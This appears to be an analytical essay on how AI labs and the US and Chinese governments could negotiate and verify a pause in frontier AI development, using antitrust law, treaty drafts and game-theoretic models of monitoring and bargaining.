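Requiring more rivals to sign gives more protection but lets more companies block the deal. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If Chinese labs kept going, a joint six-week delay by the American labs would use up 12% to 23% of a lead of that size. American labs could therefore begin a pause without Chinese signatures, though a long one would probably need an agreement between the US and Chinese governments.

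**What triggers the pause.** OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed perplexity as a shared measure of capability. It measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gave probability q_i to the i-th word that actually appeared, its perplexity over N words is

exp( −(1/N) Σ ln q_i ).

A model that gave every correct word a probability of 1/8 would have a perplexity of 8, and lower scores are better. The measure is precise, but a model scores better on text it has already seen, so a referee would have to keep the test text secret. Perplexity also doesn't measure danger directly, because later training can make a model much better at hacking without improving its prediction of ordinary text. OpenAI's post partly addresses this by making the first threshold depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

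Anthropic has given evaluators access, and they could act as referees if other labs gave them the same access. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* presents its ideas as a starting point for shared standards, but Constantin notes that it names no first limit, no checker and no penalty. A rival that agrees with the post therefore has no definite commitment to sign.

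### Competition law

Even labs that wanted such a deal might hesitate, because an agreement between competitors could violate American antitrust law. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) explains that Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts automatically condemn some of these, such as price fixing, but judge most others by the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm.

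A coordinated pause is a hard case because it resembles an agreement to restrict output, a classic way for cartels to raise prices. Felstead also examines a promise in OpenAI's charter to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that is close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does. OpenAI could stop competing on its own, but the other project would presumably have to accept its help, and that acceptance might legally count as an agreement.

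The legal risk matters even if the labs would win in court. If a lab expects legal costs of L from pausing under an agreement, a joint pause is worth 4 − L to it. When t is 3 and L is above 1, the lab does better by racing while its rival pauses, which turns a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma.

This risk gives labs a reason to prefer clauses like Anthropic's, which one company can adopt alone, over a signed joint text. Adopting a clause alone still carries some risk, because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, has acted against companies that merely invited a rival to collude. A public offer to pause if others do could therefore attract its attention. Asking Congress for a law is much less risky, since American courts generally protect joint lobbying. Amodei wrote in September that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need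 government support.

Felstead proposes several remedies:

- Congress could amend the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which applies the rule of reason to joint research and limits damages to the actual loss instead of three times that amount. The act excludes agreements that restrict output, so the amendment would have to admit pauses that demonstrably reduce risk and are transparent, time-limited and open to review.
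- Congress could exempt the sharing of information about AI dangers, as it did for cybersecurity threats in 2015.
- The Justice Department and the FTC could restore and update their guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which they withdrew in December 2024.
- Labs could ask the Justice Department to review a specific plan before they carry it out.

The first remedy would help most with a pause, because the other three leave the ban on output restrictions in place. An exemption for sharing information would let a lab warn its rivals about a failed test but would not clearly let them all pause together. A favourable review from the Justice Department could reassure the labs that asked for it, though private plaintiffs could still sue.

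A good reason to keep any exemption narrow is that a few leading labs could use a safety agreement to shut out smaller competitors, or to delay an expensive new generation of models while they earned more from the current one. Felstead's condition that pauses be time-limited and open to review would make both harder. Naming an outside referee would also help, since a cartel would want to decide for itself when to start selling again.

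### Blaming the others

A drawback of competitor clauses is that every lab can claim it would be more careful if the others were. Customers and regulators cannot easily check this claim, and all the labs can make it at once while none slows down. Mowshowitz (2026) makes a related criticism of Anthropic in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Amodei hopes for a "race to the top", in which a leading lab's good practices spread to its competitors. Mowshowitz replies that by racing to stay in front, Anthropic also pushes its competitors to race towards superintelligence.

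This objection is strong against clauses that let a lab relax its safeguards, because the lab can usually find a rival whose safeguards look worse. It is weaker against what Anthropic promises to do when it is clearly ahead, since a lab with no close rival can't use one as an excuse. But Anthropic judges the size of its own lead, and American labs are only months apart, so the promise may never take effect.

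Returning to unconditional promises would stop labs from using rivals' behavior as an excuse, but Anthropic's history suggests that such promises may not last. It kept its pause commitment for more than two years, then dropped it as competition intensified. A promise offers no protection once a lab abandons it under pressure, and rivals that expect the lab to do so have no reason to rely on the promise.

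When a lab's promise takes effect only once others sign, it is easier to check who is to blame if a deal fails. If Anthropic published a complete text with a named trigger and referee, OpenAI and Google would have to explain which term they objected to if they refused to sign. If they signed and Anthropic then withdrew, its earlier complaints about competitors would look insincere. A lab could still propose terms that it knew its rivals would reject, such as a trigger that only their models would meet. This would be less of a problem if the referee drafted the text.

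EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic intends to publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development by that date. If the framework includes terms that a rival could sign, OpenAI's response will be better evidence of its willingness to slow down than its call for shared limits was.

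## A verified pause between the United States and China

American labs would be reluctant to pause for long unless Chinese labs paused too, and only their governments could arrange that. In 2026 the two governments began to negotiate over AI, but nothing they have announced would slow its development.

### The talks of 2026

At a summit in Beijing in May, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to start new talks on AI safety. American officials spoke of a protocol that would keep the most powerful models away from non-state actors, such as criminals and terrorists. The Next Web called Trump's account of the meeting "less a substantive AI-policy announcement than a procedural signal".

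On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed to Chinese officials in New York that each country warn the other about serious AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the proposal left out American controls on chip exports. Later that week, while Xi was visiting Washington, the governments set up a regular dialogue and agreed to create the warning channel. Their announcements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), match almost word for word, except that the White House version has "super intelligence" where the Chinese version has "AI". Trump also said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

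In November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. At a meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump and Xi agreed that a human should be involved in any major military action (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Also in Shenzhen, Trump opposed global rules on AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Three days before the meeting, the Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in other countries.

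The warning channel remains vague. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that no public statement had explained who would staff it or what would follow an alert. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### Why the narrow issue is easier

Neither government wants criminals to have a model that can break into power grids. According to a contributor to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Beijing also worries that American firms will build powerful hacking tools and deny China access to them, leaving Chinese networks exposed.

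Suppose that securing its models costs each country 2. Doing so is worth 3 to the country itself and 1 to the other, because thieves could use a stolen model against either. These invented values give the following payoffs:

| | The other country secures its models | The other country does not |
|---|---|---|
| This country secures its models | 2 | 1 |
| This country does not | 1 | 0 |

Each country does better by securing its models whatever the other does, so a deal to secure them needs little inspection. A country that secretly broke the deal would mostly hurt itself. A pause needs more inspection, because a country that secretly kept training could gain a lead over a rival that had stopped.

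The same feature makes the narrow deal less valuable. If both countries would secure their models anyway, a protocol adds only what they cannot do alone, such as passing on warnings and comparing tests. Barrett found the same trade-off in environmental treaties.

Some versions of the protocol could still fall outside the ZOPA. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba publish the weights of many of their models, which lets anyone run them. A ban on publishing the weights of powerful models would therefore burden China more than the United States. If the ban raised China's cost from 2 to 4, signing would be worth 0 to China, while refusing would be worth 1 as long as the Americans still secured their own models.

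Leaving chip exports out of the talks kept the dispute over chips from blocking the warning channel, but it also meant that China could not accept stronger safety terms in return for chips. Warnings are also risky because they reveal to a rival what has gone wrong. Former American officials quoted in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) value the talks partly for what they show about China's advances and vulnerabilities. Chinese officials can see this too, which gives them a reason to share less.

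### Two proposals for a pause

In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which argues that superintelligence could cause human extinction, published a draft agreement proposing a coalition led by the United States and China. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) defines superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks.

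In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a detailed scenario in which the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group recommends this scenario but does not predict it.

| | MIRI's draft | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| Limits | No training runs above 10^24 operations, and no research that leads towards superintelligence | An agreement in 2029 not to race, then a pause in 2035 at the level of top human experts |
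| Verification | Inspectors monitor all large groups of AI chips, and officials interview researchers | Countries declare their computing power, and inspectors count chips and audit data centres |
| Enforcement | Diplomacy and sanctions, then other ways of disrupting a project | Worldwide enforcement of the limits |
| Exit | When experts agree that alignment methods work and other safeguards are in place, possibly after decades | Development restarts in 2040 |

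MIRI's limit of 10^24 operations per training run is strict, at about a quarter of the computing used to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need approval and monitoring, while smaller ones would need neither.

Inspectors would start by finding existing chips, using sales records, compulsory reports, intelligence, electricity use, tips from whistleblowers and inspections at short notice. They would also track new chips from the few factories that make them. Anyone with more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, would have to keep them in a monitored site, where inspectors would check whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones. Inspectors would need physical access at first, though tamper-resistant devices on the chips might later handle some of these checks.

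A rough calculation shows why the draft sets such a low limit on private chips. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second at its peak, and training might achieve 40% of that. At that rate, sixteen chips would need about five years to reach 10^24 operations. A secret run a hundred times larger would take about 16,000 chips six months. Either government could afford those chips, which would cost roughly $500 million at the price the draft gives, so inspectors would need to be able to find a single hidden data centre.

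Counting chips isn't enough if methods keep improving. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, after four years, a training run at the legal limit would achieve what takes 81 times as much computing today. The draft therefore also restricts research, and relies on interviews and whistleblowers among the thousands or tens of thousands of people able to do such research.

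Plan A also tries to slow progress in methods, but it would make research public. In the comments on the AI Futures Project's announcement, one reader objected that someone might publish a method efficient enough to produce superintelligence on modest hardware. A co-author of the plan replied that restricting what researchers may say would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Another reader said a problem with secrecy is that if only the two governments knew about such a method, each could run it without the other's knowledge.

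Both plans depend on immature inspection methods. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, notes that Plan A aims to cover about 99% of the world's AI computing power. Yet the plan's own assessment, he points out, lists core verification work as not started or not on track. He also doubts that the parties could go from prototypes to worldwide enforcement in about three years. Even with perfect equipment, he argues, the parties would have to trust the first declarations of how many chips exist.

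### How much monitoring a pause needs

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) sets out conditions under which two countries would both sign a pause and keep it. In its model, one country leads the other by six months, and each can pause or secretly advance.

A country's payoff is its chance of surviving multiplied by the value of what it would have if it survived, minus its costs. Survival is worth 1, and control over the technology is worth another 4, which the countries share equally unless one breaks away.

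| Outcome for one country | Chance of survival | Value if it survives | Cost | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both countries pause | 90% | 3 | 0.2 | 2.5 |
| It advances secretly and the rival doesn't respond in time | 80% | 5 | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both countries race | 60% | 3 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It waits while the rival advances | 80% | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

If either country refuses the deal, both race, so each has a reservation value of 1.0. A pause is worth 2.5 to each, well inside the zone of possible agreement. But a country that cheats without being stopped gets 3.2, so the two face a prisoner's dilemma.

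Monitoring can remove that temptation. Let m be the number of times per month that inspectors would discover a secret advance, on average, and w the response window, the number of months a country has to act before its rival's breach becomes decisive. The chance that inspectors miss the breach for the whole window is e^(−mw). If they find it in time, the other country restarts its own programme and both get 1.0. The threat to restart is believable because waiting would leave the other country with only 0.6.

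A country will therefore comply if

2.5 ≥ 1.0 × (1 − e^(−mw)) + 3.2 × e^(−mw).

Subtracting 1.0 from both sides gives 1.5 ≥ 2.2e^(−mw), and taking logarithms gives

m ≥ ln(2.2/1.5) / w ≈ 0.383 / w.

Monitoring at rate m also costs each country 27m. Each will sign only if 2.5 − 27m ≥ 1.0, so

m ≤ 1.5/27 ≈ 0.0556.

A deal is possible only when the monitoring that deters cheating costs no more than the countries will pay. Combining the two limits gives

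w ≥ 0.383 / 0.0556 ≈ 6.89 months.

At the start of the pause, the follower would need 12 months to catch up, so w is 12 and the required rate is 0.0319. At that rate, inspectors would have only a 32% chance of catching a cheat in time. This is enough to deter a country that cares only about its average payoff, because getting caught lowers that payoff by 1.5 while success raises it by only 0.7.

A government or its defence ministry might find a 68% chance of missing a breach unacceptable, even in a deal that satisfies Gan's conditions. To bring the chance down to 10%, the countries would need a rate of 0.192, which would cost each of them 5.2, over three times what each gains from the pause. Even at the highest rate they would pay for, a secret advance would succeed about half the time.

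### Why the zone closes

The follower needs 12 months to erase a six-month lead because it makes much of its progress by copying the leader, and it has less and less to copy as it gets closer. If copying at first contributes u times as much as the follower's own research, and that research proceeds at a constant speed, catching up takes

(1 + u) ln(1 + u) / u

times the original lead. With u at 3.9, this is about 2.

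During a pause, companies can keep building data centres to serve their customers. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, which doubles research capacity every year. The gap between the countries' models stays the same, but a secret programme that starts later in the pause has more computing power and so needs less time to catch up.

| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time, in months | Monitoring rate needed | Payoff after paying for monitoring |
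|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.70 |

The catch-up time falls below the 6.89-month minimum at month 18.9. By month 24, inspectors could still deter cheating, but each country would do better by racing than by paying them.

The date depends heavily on the assumptions:

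| Change to the example | Last month in which a deal is possible |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do equal safety research during the pause | 25.5 |
| The leader would get 55% of the control in a race | 10.8 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never |

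With monitoring at half the cost, the zone doesn't close at month 31.8. By then, so little of the example's 36-month pause remains that the leader will restart before a cheating follower can catch up. The game no longer applies after that point.

The payoffs are illustrative, and Gan states that the values of survival and control are not based on evidence. Fairly small changes to these values shift the results. If control is worth 6 instead of 4, the same formulas raise the minimum window to 8.63 months, and the zone closes just before month 12. The finding that the zone shrinks as computing power grows is much better supported than any particular date.

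The model also assumes that overtaking a paused leader is decisive in itself. In the same simulation, a follower that cheated from the first day would overtake the leader during the pause, but the leader would still reach the final milestone first once it restarted. If all that mattered were reaching that milestone first, the follower would gain little by cheating.

A possible deal does not guarantee cooperation either. A country that expects the other to cheat has no reason to wait, because waiting would get it at most the 1.0 it would get by racing. So mutual racing remains an equilibrium even after both countries have signed.

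American chip controls have conflicting effects in this model. They slow the follower's own research, and a 25% cut in its research speed raises its catch-up time from 12 months to 13.5. But if the controls also give the United States a larger share of control in an open race, China gains less from a pause and has more reason to cheat.

The window shrinks because computing power grows, so an agreement could instead limit that growth. One commenter on Plan A preferred this to letting countries build many more data centres, and guessed that it could delay superintelligence by 15 to 30 years. Plan A's own 60-month pause would probably need either such a limit or much cheaper monitoring than the example assumes.

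### Secrets, shifting power and other parties

Gan counts the cost of inspections but not the damage they might do to a country's security. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that this damage is the main obstacle to arms control. Inspectors need to see enough to confirm that a country is complying, but what they see may help a rival attack it. An inspector in a data centre might learn about military projects, weaknesses in its defences or the design of a valuable model.

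Suppose inspections expose secrets worth 0.5 to each country, whether or not anyone cheats. The most each will pay for monitoring then falls from 1.5 to 1.0, the minimum window rises to 10.3 months, and the zone closes before month 6. If the secrets are worth more than 0.64, no deal is possible even at the start. Equipment that confirms what a chip is doing without revealing its data might therefore extend a pause more than extra inspectors would.

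Robert Powell described a different problem in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006). A state that expects to grow stronger cannot reliably promise not to use its strength later, so a declining rival may prefer to act while it still can. In a pause, the leader's visible advantage stays constant while its time to respond shrinks. If its officials expect the deal to fail at month 19, they might restart at month 12, when they would still have more than eight months' protection. The follower would expect this and might prepare to restart earlier still. Gan's game leaves out this unravelling because it considers each review date separately.

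The model also treats each country as one decision-maker. An American president who signed a pause would need labs to obey it, Congress to pay for inspectors and the next president to keep the promise. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would give up the American lead and impose costs on industry and financial markets. Labs would lose less than under a complete shutdown because they could keep selling access to existing models, but investors who had paid for chips to train much larger models would still have reason to lobby against the agreement.

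Countries outside the deal could weaken it. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States and China stopped, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. They expect the two powers to bring in nearly every other country through pressure and access to AI infrastructure. This would be easier to achieve than the universal declarations that both countries have declined to sign, because two governments would write the terms and they already have influence over the rest. But a country that makes essential equipment or chips, such as the Netherlands or Taiwan, could demand a lot for its cooperation, because inspectors could not track new chips without it.

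### Terms for leaving

A government may be more willing to sign if it knows how it can leave. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examined earlier treaties on nuclear weapons, biological weapons, warships and the environment. None of them set conditions for ending the whole treaty once it had achieved its purpose. Most of their exit terms covered withdrawal by a single country.

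A fixed end date is easy to verify, but labs can prepare for it by stockpiling chips and planning large training runs. Waiting for scientists to agree that AI is safe fits the purpose of a pause better, but governments may disagree with the scientists or try to influence them. Finke recommends combining the two, with limits that last for a fixed period while a new organisation works out when development could safely resume.

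Countries could also withdraw in extraordinary circumstances by giving four months' notice. This notice period is based on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement obtains enough chips to compete and starts building a data centre. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so the signatories could resume development before that country finished building.

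In Gan's example, a right to leave openly does little harm. The other country would restart as soon as it received notice, so the country that left would get 1.0 instead of 2.5. Such a right could even discourage cheating, because a government whose circumstances had changed would have a legal way out.

In this example, the countries could also agree to a short, renewable pause. If the first term lasted less than 12 months, a follower that cheated could not catch up before the leader restarted. The countries could then renew the pause for shorter and shorter terms, at most about seven months at month 18 and under six at month 24. Inspectors would have to check at each renewal that neither side had made secret progress, because a cheat could otherwise carry its gains into the next term. Frequent renewals would also give opponents in each country regular chances to end the agreement.

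### The case against signing

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market research group in Washington, argued against global controls on AI in *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics* (2023). He thought rival states would not comply, and enforcing the controls could require dangerous measures such as worldwide surveillance or military force. Others object that the United States would fall behind. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) quotes a commentator at the American Enterprise Institute who wrote that a moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China".

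That warning is right about a pause by one country. In Gan's example, a country that waits while its rival advances gets a payoff of 0.6, the worst available. The warning doesn't apply to a pause that both countries keep, because neither gains on the other.

Thierer's objection about cheating is right if nobody checks, because a country then gains 0.7 from a secret advance. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspections, in 1972 and then expanded its secret weapons programme. Inspections can overcome the objection for longer if monitoring is cheaper, but not at all if it is expensive.

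The strongest argument against signing is that the example may understate what each country would lose from a pause. It sets that loss at only 0.2, although a pause might delay new medicines and economic growth for years. Raising the loss to 0.45 increases the minimum window to 12.2 months, which rules out a deal from the start. Officials who put the risk of catastrophe at 20% in a race and 15% when one country advances alone, instead of 40% and 20%, would also reject a deal, because the minimum window would be almost 22 months. They would still prefer a perfectly verified pause with no losses to a race, but they wouldn't accept the losses that a real one would bring.

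### Whether self-interest could be enough

Roussel and colleagues argue that two countries might pause out of self-interest if they feared losing control of superintelligence enough. They measure this fear by K, the cost of losing control compared with the benefit of winning safely. A country should join a pause that its rival is keeping if

K ≥ W(1 − e^(−B))P / (1 − s) − 1.

W is the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1. P is the rival's chance of winning if both pause, s is the chance that a racing country stays safe, and B is the boost a country gets from racing. With W at 1, s at 0.85 and B at 1.5, two equal countries should keep a mutual pause if K is at least about 1.6. If one has a 90% chance of winning, the leader will pause anyway, but the follower is harder to persuade because it needs a K of about 3.7.

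If the two countries are equals, a K of 1.6 makes a pause stable but doesn't rule out a race, because each might still fear that the other would advance. A country would pause regardless of what its rival did only if K were above about 8.9. Between those values, each country has to trust the other to pause, as in a stag hunt.

Gan's example can test the argument, with one change. It gives a country nothing after a catastrophe, so suppose that a catastrophe instead counts as a loss of L:

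| L | Both pause | Secret advance | Both race | Wait while the rival advances | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | 3.2 | 1.0 | 0.6 | A deal needs a window of 6.9 months |
| 1 | 2.4 | 3.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | A deal needs a window of 4.3 months |
| 4 | 2.1 | 2.4 | −0.6 | −0.2 | Cheating pays, and the victim won't restart |
| 8 | 1.7 | 1.6 | −2.2 | −1.0 | Cheating no longer pays |

When L is above 7, the self-interest argument holds and the countries need no monitoring. A little fear also helps, because it makes a race less attractive and shortens the window a deal requires. But when L is between 2 and 7, more fear can make agreement harder. A country that discovers a breach would rather wait than start a dangerous race, so the country that cheated knows the threat to restart is empty.

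Gan finds a similar gap when a race carries an 80% risk of catastrophe, as in the simulation behind the example. For the first six months, no amount of monitoring can deter cheating. After that, safety research has made a race survivable enough for the threat to race to be believable, and a deal is possible until month 10.4. In this middle range, countries would need a punishment other than racing, such as the sanctions in MIRI's draft.

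Roussel and colleagues cite evidence that concern is rising, including opinion polls, open letters and the government institutes that followed the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. For example, they cite President Biden's executive order on AI safety, but Trump revoked it in January 2025 and was still resisting new guardrails in September 2026.

The two governments' actions are probably a better guide to their beliefs than polls are. In the table, once L exceeds 2, a country whose rival won't stop does better by waiting than by racing. Neither government has told its labs to wait, which suggests that both think the danger is smaller than that, or that the dangerous part of the race hasn't begun. Either way, self-interest alone won't produce a pause yet, and a deal would depend on inspections that both countries could accept.

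## When preferences change or cannot be checked

Most of the calculations so far give each party a fixed set of scores. Sebenius conceded in *Challenging conventional explanations of international cooperation* that negotiation analysis, like game theory, doesn't explain where preferences come from, although it allows them to change. Real parties hide their preferences, misread each other's and revise their own when their forecasts change. Many also disagree internally, so they have no single set of preferences.

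### Hidden preferences

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, studied one seller, one buyer and one object. Each party knows what the object is worth to them, but knows only the range in which the other's value lies. Myerson and Satterthwaite looked for a procedure that would lead to a trade whenever the buyer values the object more, under three conditions: each party does best by being honest, neither expects to lose by taking part, and nobody outside pays a subsidy. They proved that no such procedure exists if the two values are independent and their ranges overlap, with every value in each range possible.

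The proof covers every kind of haggling, bidding and mediation. In place of any bargaining game, a mediator could ask both parties for their values and then make the moves each would have made. Honest answers would lead to the same result as the game, so if no procedure based on honest answers works, no game does either.

Suppose both values are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Trade is worthwhile half the time, and the average gain is 1/6, counting cases without trade as zero. To make honesty each party's best strategy, a procedure that never missed a worthwhile trade would have to give each of them 1/6 on average. That totals 1/3, but trade produces only 1/6, so an outsider would have to supply the other 1/6.

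Without a subsidy, the best possible procedure completes a trade only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4. This happens with probability (3/4)²/2 = 9/32, or about 28%. The missed trades have the smallest gains, so the procedure still captures 27/32, or 84%, of the total possible gains.

A simple game achieves this result. Each side names a price, and they trade at the midpoint if the buyer's price is higher. In equilibrium, a seller with value v₁ asks for (2/3)v₁ + 1/4 and a buyer with value v₂ offers (2/3)v₂ + 1/12. If their values are 0.4 and 0.6, the seller asks for about 0.52 and the buyer offers about 0.48, so they don't trade and miss a gain of 0.2.

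A lab and a regulator discussing an extra month of testing face a similar problem if neither knows whether the month is worth more to the public than it costs the lab. They might miss a good deal even if both act rationally. The problem disappears when everyone knows a deal is worthwhile. For example, if the seller's value is always below 0.4 and the buyer's is always above 0.6, both gain from trading at a fixed price of 0.5. Hidden preferences should therefore hinder talks about a long pause more than talks about a cheap measure that everyone wants.

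The theorem also assumes that the parties can pay each other, which a lab and its regulator normally can't. Figueroa (2026), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading*, considers deals over several assets and gives international agreements as an example, but notes that money is central to most such negotiations.

Lecture notes from Ohio State University describe a way around the theorem when each party starts with half of the object. Both report their values, and whoever reports the higher value buys the other half for a third of that higher value. With values of 0.6 and 0.3, the buyer pays 0.2 for a half worth 0.3 to the buyer and 0.15 to the seller. Neither party knows beforehand whether it will buy or sell, so the temptation to exaggerate as a seller offsets the temptation to understate as a buyer. Labs could similarly agree on the rules for a pause before they know whose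 model will trigger it. But a lab with a clear lead already has a good idea of how the rules would affect it.

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why states fight when both would be better off agreeing to the same outcome without fighting. Part of his answer is that leaders have private information about their strength and resolve, and reasons to misrepresent it. Asking them doesn't help, because if one state would demand less after hearing that the other was ready to fight, every state would claim to be ready, and the claim would mean nothing. In July 1914, Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia, but Germany's secretary of state had already predicted "some blustering" from St Petersburg.

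A party that has to guess another's limit may rationally choose a demand that often fails. Suppose a regulator makes one take-it-or-leave-it demand of strictness x, which is worth x to the regulator if accepted. The strictest demand the lab will accept is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10. The regulator's expected gain is x(10 − x)/10, which is highest when x is 5. The lab then refuses half the time, although a milder demand would have suited both. A lab that could prove its limit would avoid these failures, but a lab that can only state its limit has the same reason to exaggerate as L had in the worked example.

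One remedy is a costly signal, an action that a party would not take if its claim were false. Suppose a lab gains 5 if others believe that it would join a pause. By delaying several weeks, a sincere lab loses 3 and a lab that is pretending loses 6, so only the sincere lab delays. If the pretender would lose only 4, both labs delay and observers learn nothing. OpenAI's September pause and Anthropic's six-week delay are better evidence than either company's speeches because both companies gave something up. But outsiders don't know how much, and a company that mainly wanted good publicity might also have accepted a short delay.

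Costly signals can also be dangerous. Fearon points out that a state may mobilise troops to show its resolve and so create a real risk of war. Similarly, a government that builds huge data centres to show that it could win an AI race would make such a race easier to start.

### Hidden conduct

Fearon distinguishes private information from commitment problems, in which a party would later have a reason to break the deal. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* argues that both could lead states to attack a rival close to superintelligence, and that commitment problems add more to the danger.

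Hidden preferences and hidden actions need different remedies. In Myerson and Satterthwaite's model, the buyer and seller hide how much they value the object, but each can see whether the other hands over the money or the object. In the example of a pause between the United States and China, both governments know all the payoffs, but either could train models in secret. Inspectors might detect that training, but they could not discover the least that either government would have accepted. A neutral analyst could learn both governments' minimums in confidence without learning whether a data centre was complying with the pause.

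Hidden preferences matter more when verification is weak. In the two-lab pause game, a lab that would get 3 from racing alone keeps a joint pause, while one that would get 5 breaks it. A rival doesn't need to know which kind of lab it is dealing with if a referee would catch any breach quickly. Without a referee, the rival has to guess from the lab's statements and past behaviour.

### Misread preferences

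Negotiators also misjudge preferences that nobody is trying to hide. Thompson and Hastie (1990), in *Social perception in negotiation*, found that most people start a negotiation expecting the other side's interests to be completely opposed to their own. *To Err Is Human* (Drake, 1995) describes their experiment, in which 180 people bargained over the sale of a car. They had to agree on the financing, delivery date, colour and tax rate, with five possible terms for each. Financing and delivery mattered more to one side, and colour and tax to the other.

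The researchers asked participants at the start, after five minutes and at the end to estimate the other side's payoffs. Nearly all made what psychologists call the fixed-sum or fixed-pie error. For example, a seller who could earn up to $4,000 on financing would assume the buyer's payoffs ran over the same range in the opposite order.

This mistake can be expensive. Suppose financing is worth up to $4,000 to the seller and $1,000 to the buyer, and the tax rate is worth the reverse. If they split both issues evenly, each gets $2,500. If each wins the issue that matters more to them, each gets $4,000. Thompson and Hastie found that negotiators did most of their learning in the first few minutes, and that those who learned early earned more. Their *Judgment tasks and biases in negotiation* found the same initial assumption in negotiators' ratings and in what they said while thinking aloud.

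People even miss outcomes that both sides want. *The Mythical Fixed Pie* (Bazerman, 2003) describes a simulation by Thompson with eight issues, two of which involved no conflict. On at least one of these two, 39% of pairs failed to agree on the outcome both preferred. *Lose-lose agreements in interdependent decision making* (Thompson and Hrebec, 1996) reviewed 32 experiments. Negotiators in those experiments missed a shared preference in one in five agreements, according to *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (Yang and Nyarko, 2026).

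Later studies suggest that the error is widespread but depends on the setting. Drake tested negotiators from different cultures and found that culture affected their errors no more than other features of the negotiation did. In *The Self‑Serving Veil of Justice*, Matsunaga, Aoki and colleagues (2025) studied 947 people in Japan and the United Kingdom and concluded that self-centred judgements encouraged zero-sum thinking even in fair settings. The error may be weaker in talks among several labs than in talks between two. *The “Fixed” Pie Perception and Strategy in Dyadic versus Multiparty Negotiations* (2020) reported three studies in which people in larger groups held weaker fixed-pie beliefs than people in pairs and reached equally efficient deals.

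Distrust can make people misread a deal. Bazerman recalls a congressman who reasoned during the Cold War that a nuclear treaty good for the Russians "can't be in our best interest". He also reports a 1990 study in which Lee Ross and Connie Stillinger asked people about an arms reduction proposal. When the interviewer attributed it to the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev, 56% thought it favoured the Soviet Union and 28% thought it favoured both sides equally. When people believed it came from President Reagan, the figures were 27% and 45%.

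The American and Chinese announcements on AI in September 2026 used almost identical wording. This let each government present the terms as its own, though that may not have been the purpose. The two governments recognised at least one shared interest but may have missed others.

Yang and Nyarko tested a remedy based on Raiffa's proposal to look for improvements after the parties have signed. They recruited 344 people to negotiate in pairs over the sale of a web domain. In half of the experiment, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 then interviewed each party in confidence and proposed a new deal, which replaced the old one only if both accepted. Both parties accepted 87% of the time. The proposals rarely changed the price and mostly added other terms. Participants who had this help rated their satisfaction with the final agreement 0.74 points higher on a seven-point scale.

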